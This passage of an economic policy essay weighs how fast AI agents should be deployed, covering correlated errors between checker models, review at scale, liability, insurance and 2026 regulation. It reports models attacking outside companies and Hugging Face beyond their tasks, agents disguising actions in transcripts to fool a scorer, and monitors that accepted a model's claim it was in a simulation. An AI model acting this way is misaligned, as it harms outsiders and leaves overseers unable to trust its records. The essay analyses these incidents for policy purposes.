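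Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a faster-improving technology can justify slower adoption if the possible damage is large. The possible damage grows with the technology's capabilities, while a short delay gives up only a small part of a large long-run gain.

In this model people learn about the danger by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms may appear only when people use the technology, so people learn nothing about them by waiting. This difference greatly affects when early adoption is worthwhile. Suppose that there are two periods, and that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each but does damage of 4 in each if it proves harmful. After one period, people learn whether it is harmful, either by using it or by waiting. The table gives the highest chance of harm at which immediate adoption is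 still worthwhile in each case.

| What reveals the harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only use | 40% | 25% |
| Time, with or without use | 25% | 14% |

If p is the chance of harm, adopting now in the top left cell is worth 1 − 4p in the first period. It is worth 1 − p in the second, because users stop if they find harm. The total, 2 − 5p, is positive when p is below 40%. Gans also allows partial adoption, which can be best when adoption is irreversible.

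A model that runs on its developer's servers belongs mostly in the left-hand column, since the developer can switch it off. Customers may find it harder to stop using the model. A company that has hired no support workers for three years cannot replace them in a week if its AI assistant turns out to be unsafe. Open weights clearly belong in the right-hand column. The 2026 incidents are some evidence for the bottom row, because tests exposed dangerous behaviour before customers did, though this harmed the outsiders whose systems the models entered.

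### Faults that copies share

Deploying many copies of one model can make an accident larger, because the copies start with the same weights and a situation that misleads one is likely to mislead many. In Anthropic's tests, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which had the same name as the fictional target. During the Hugging Face attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board quickly joined in.

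Employers might hope to avoid this by having one model check another. Suppose each of two models wrongly accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim only 1% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate becomes

joint error = 0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

With ρ at 0.36, both models accept 4.2% of false claims, more than four times as many as independence would suggest.

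*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured this correlation using simple readings of the internal activity of 15 open-weight models. By one method, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and by another method it was slightly higher. Choosing a more accurate checker would probably help more than choosing one from another company.

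However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found some open-ended mathematics and programming questions that none of them answered correctly, so no method of choosing among their answers can get those questions right.

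These studies use questions with known answers, so they can't show how often reviewers of an agent's work make mistakes. In a more direct example, Anthropic's investigation tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation.

### More work than people can review

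Copied agents can produce far more work than people can review, as the search for these incidents shows. Anthropic first used AI agents to examine about 141,000 transcripts, but it left out some tests that had internet access, so it did not find the January case until August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts automatically and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. At one minute each, a person would need about 153,000 hours to read the flagged transcripts, or 77 years of full-time work. One minute would rarely be enough, since the runs behind the incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

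Agents can also interfere with the records that reviewers rely on. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised actions in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined, though only on a small scale. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people, but a human reviewer of the same record would also have seen a false account.

Developers can repair all hosted copies of a model at once because every copy runs on servers they control. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably block the behaviour seen in the incidents, and that the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the three main incidents. But a person who downloads an open-weight model can leave out such filters, so the model may run in conditions more like Anthropic's tests than its products.

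Repairing a model is less exact than correcting a faulty software file. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Retraining seems to have made the fault less frequent without removing it, though Anthropic is unsure how far simulation results apply elsewhere.

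The newer models also show how delay can do harm. If a successor is safer, holding it back for three months keeps customers on the more reckless model. The extra testing may reduce the successor's own faults, but overall risk could rise during those months.

Early use can reveal faults that tests miss, as it does with ordinary software. If a fault appears once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of finding it. Customers running ten million tasks a day would encounter it about ten times daily. They would still have to notice it, which is easy if an agent deletes a database and much harder if it gives slightly bad advice.

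### Restraint and pressure inside the companies

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe their employers' strongest models can be released safely. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want to stop training new models entirely. Staff also told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

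The same report contains evidence of restraint. Both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell, and have struggled to make them safe enough for release. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. These statements to a reporter are weaker evidence than forgone sales would be, and a shortage of chips could also explain why the companies keep large models in-house. Even so, a company that cared only about early revenue would probably have released more by now.

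Reputation seems to have been a weak restraint so far. Anthropic sold shares to the public less than four months after disclosing its first three incidents. Governments have put more pressure on OpenAI. Before California sued OpenAI, a coalition of 15 states demanded an account of the Hugging Face attack from the company and others, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

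Mills also reports a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Criminals and careless customers would then have no access to them, but the developer could still use them for research or sell what they produced. If internal use recovers $1 billion of the $1.5 billion in lost profit in the delay example, postponing the sale costs the developer only $0.5 billion. This is less than the $0.6 billion of harm it avoids, so the developer waits.

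But that assumes the model is harmless inside the company. If internal use carries two thirds of the risk, postponing the sale cuts the chance of an accident by only one percentage point. The developer then avoids $0.2 billion of harm, so it prefers to sell. Postponing isn't worthwhile for society either, because it avoids $1 billion of harm while the developer and users lose $1.5 billion. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model, and OpenAI's report on disabled monitoring concerned agents working inside the company. Internal use also gives outsiders less chance to discover faults, and gives the developer's staff abilities that nobody else can buy.

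### Liability, insurance, staged release and testing

Making developers pay for the harm they cause is the most direct way to address the gap in the delay calculation. If the developer in the example bore all the harm, waiting would save it $3 billion on average and cost it $1.5 billion. Liability also lets the company that knows most about the model choose the precautions. Liability works badly when victims cannot prove which model harmed them, or when the developer cannot pay. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, enough to cover a $100 billion accident. A developer worth $5 billion would go bankrupt after paying a twentieth of that damage, so it has much less reason to be careful.

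Compulsory insurance could make such a developer pay for the risk in advance if an insurer could price it, but shared faults make pricing difficult. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million through an AI fault. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. If all the firms use one model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the other. The average cost is $1 billion a year either way, but very few insurers could survive the bad year, and they could learn little about its likelihood from the good years.

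Staged release suits copied workers well in one respect. They all have the same weights, so the first thousand are a fair sample of the next million, as long as they do the same kinds of work. Staged release fails if a fault stays hidden, as the January incident did for about seven months. It also depends on the first customers using the model in the riskiest ways that later customers will.

Testing before release has the opposite weakness, because testers have to think of the dangerous situation in advance. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that combined mixed signs about whether it was real with a task that had no permitted solution. It has since added one. The company believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. Isolation costs little compared with a three-month delay, and it would have protected outsiders whatever the models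 were inclined to do.

Acemoglu and Lensman favour rules that differ between industries, because a firm's most profitable uses of the technology may not be the least harmful to society. In their model, a separate tax for each industry could bring adoption to the best speed. If governments cannot set taxes that precisely, they could ban the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen far enough. Under such a ban, an AI agent might draft marketing copy years before it was allowed to control a power station.

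### Legal duties in December 2026

Neither California nor the European Union requires developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model, as drug companies must before selling a medicine. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, requires incident reports within 72 hours, starting in January 2027.

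California's definition of a critical incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, for example, but a break-in that harms only a company's computers may not. KQED described the Hugging Face case as slipping past the law, and the state's lawsuit relies on claims of public nuisance and deception. The Act's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also far smaller than the $1.5 billion at stake in the delay example.

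Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion, based on its annualised third-quarter revenue. A fine that large could outweigh the profit from a three-month head start if the company thought the fine was likely enough.

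The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive requires member states, by 9 December 2026, to treat software, including AI, as a product whose maker is liable for defects. It covers injury to people and damage to their property or data, but not a company's business losses, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

The American government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement for the largest developers. Gan reports that the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop new models. Audits might have caught the configuration mistake behind Anthropic's incidents, but they don't reduce what a developer gains by releasing a model three months before its rivals.
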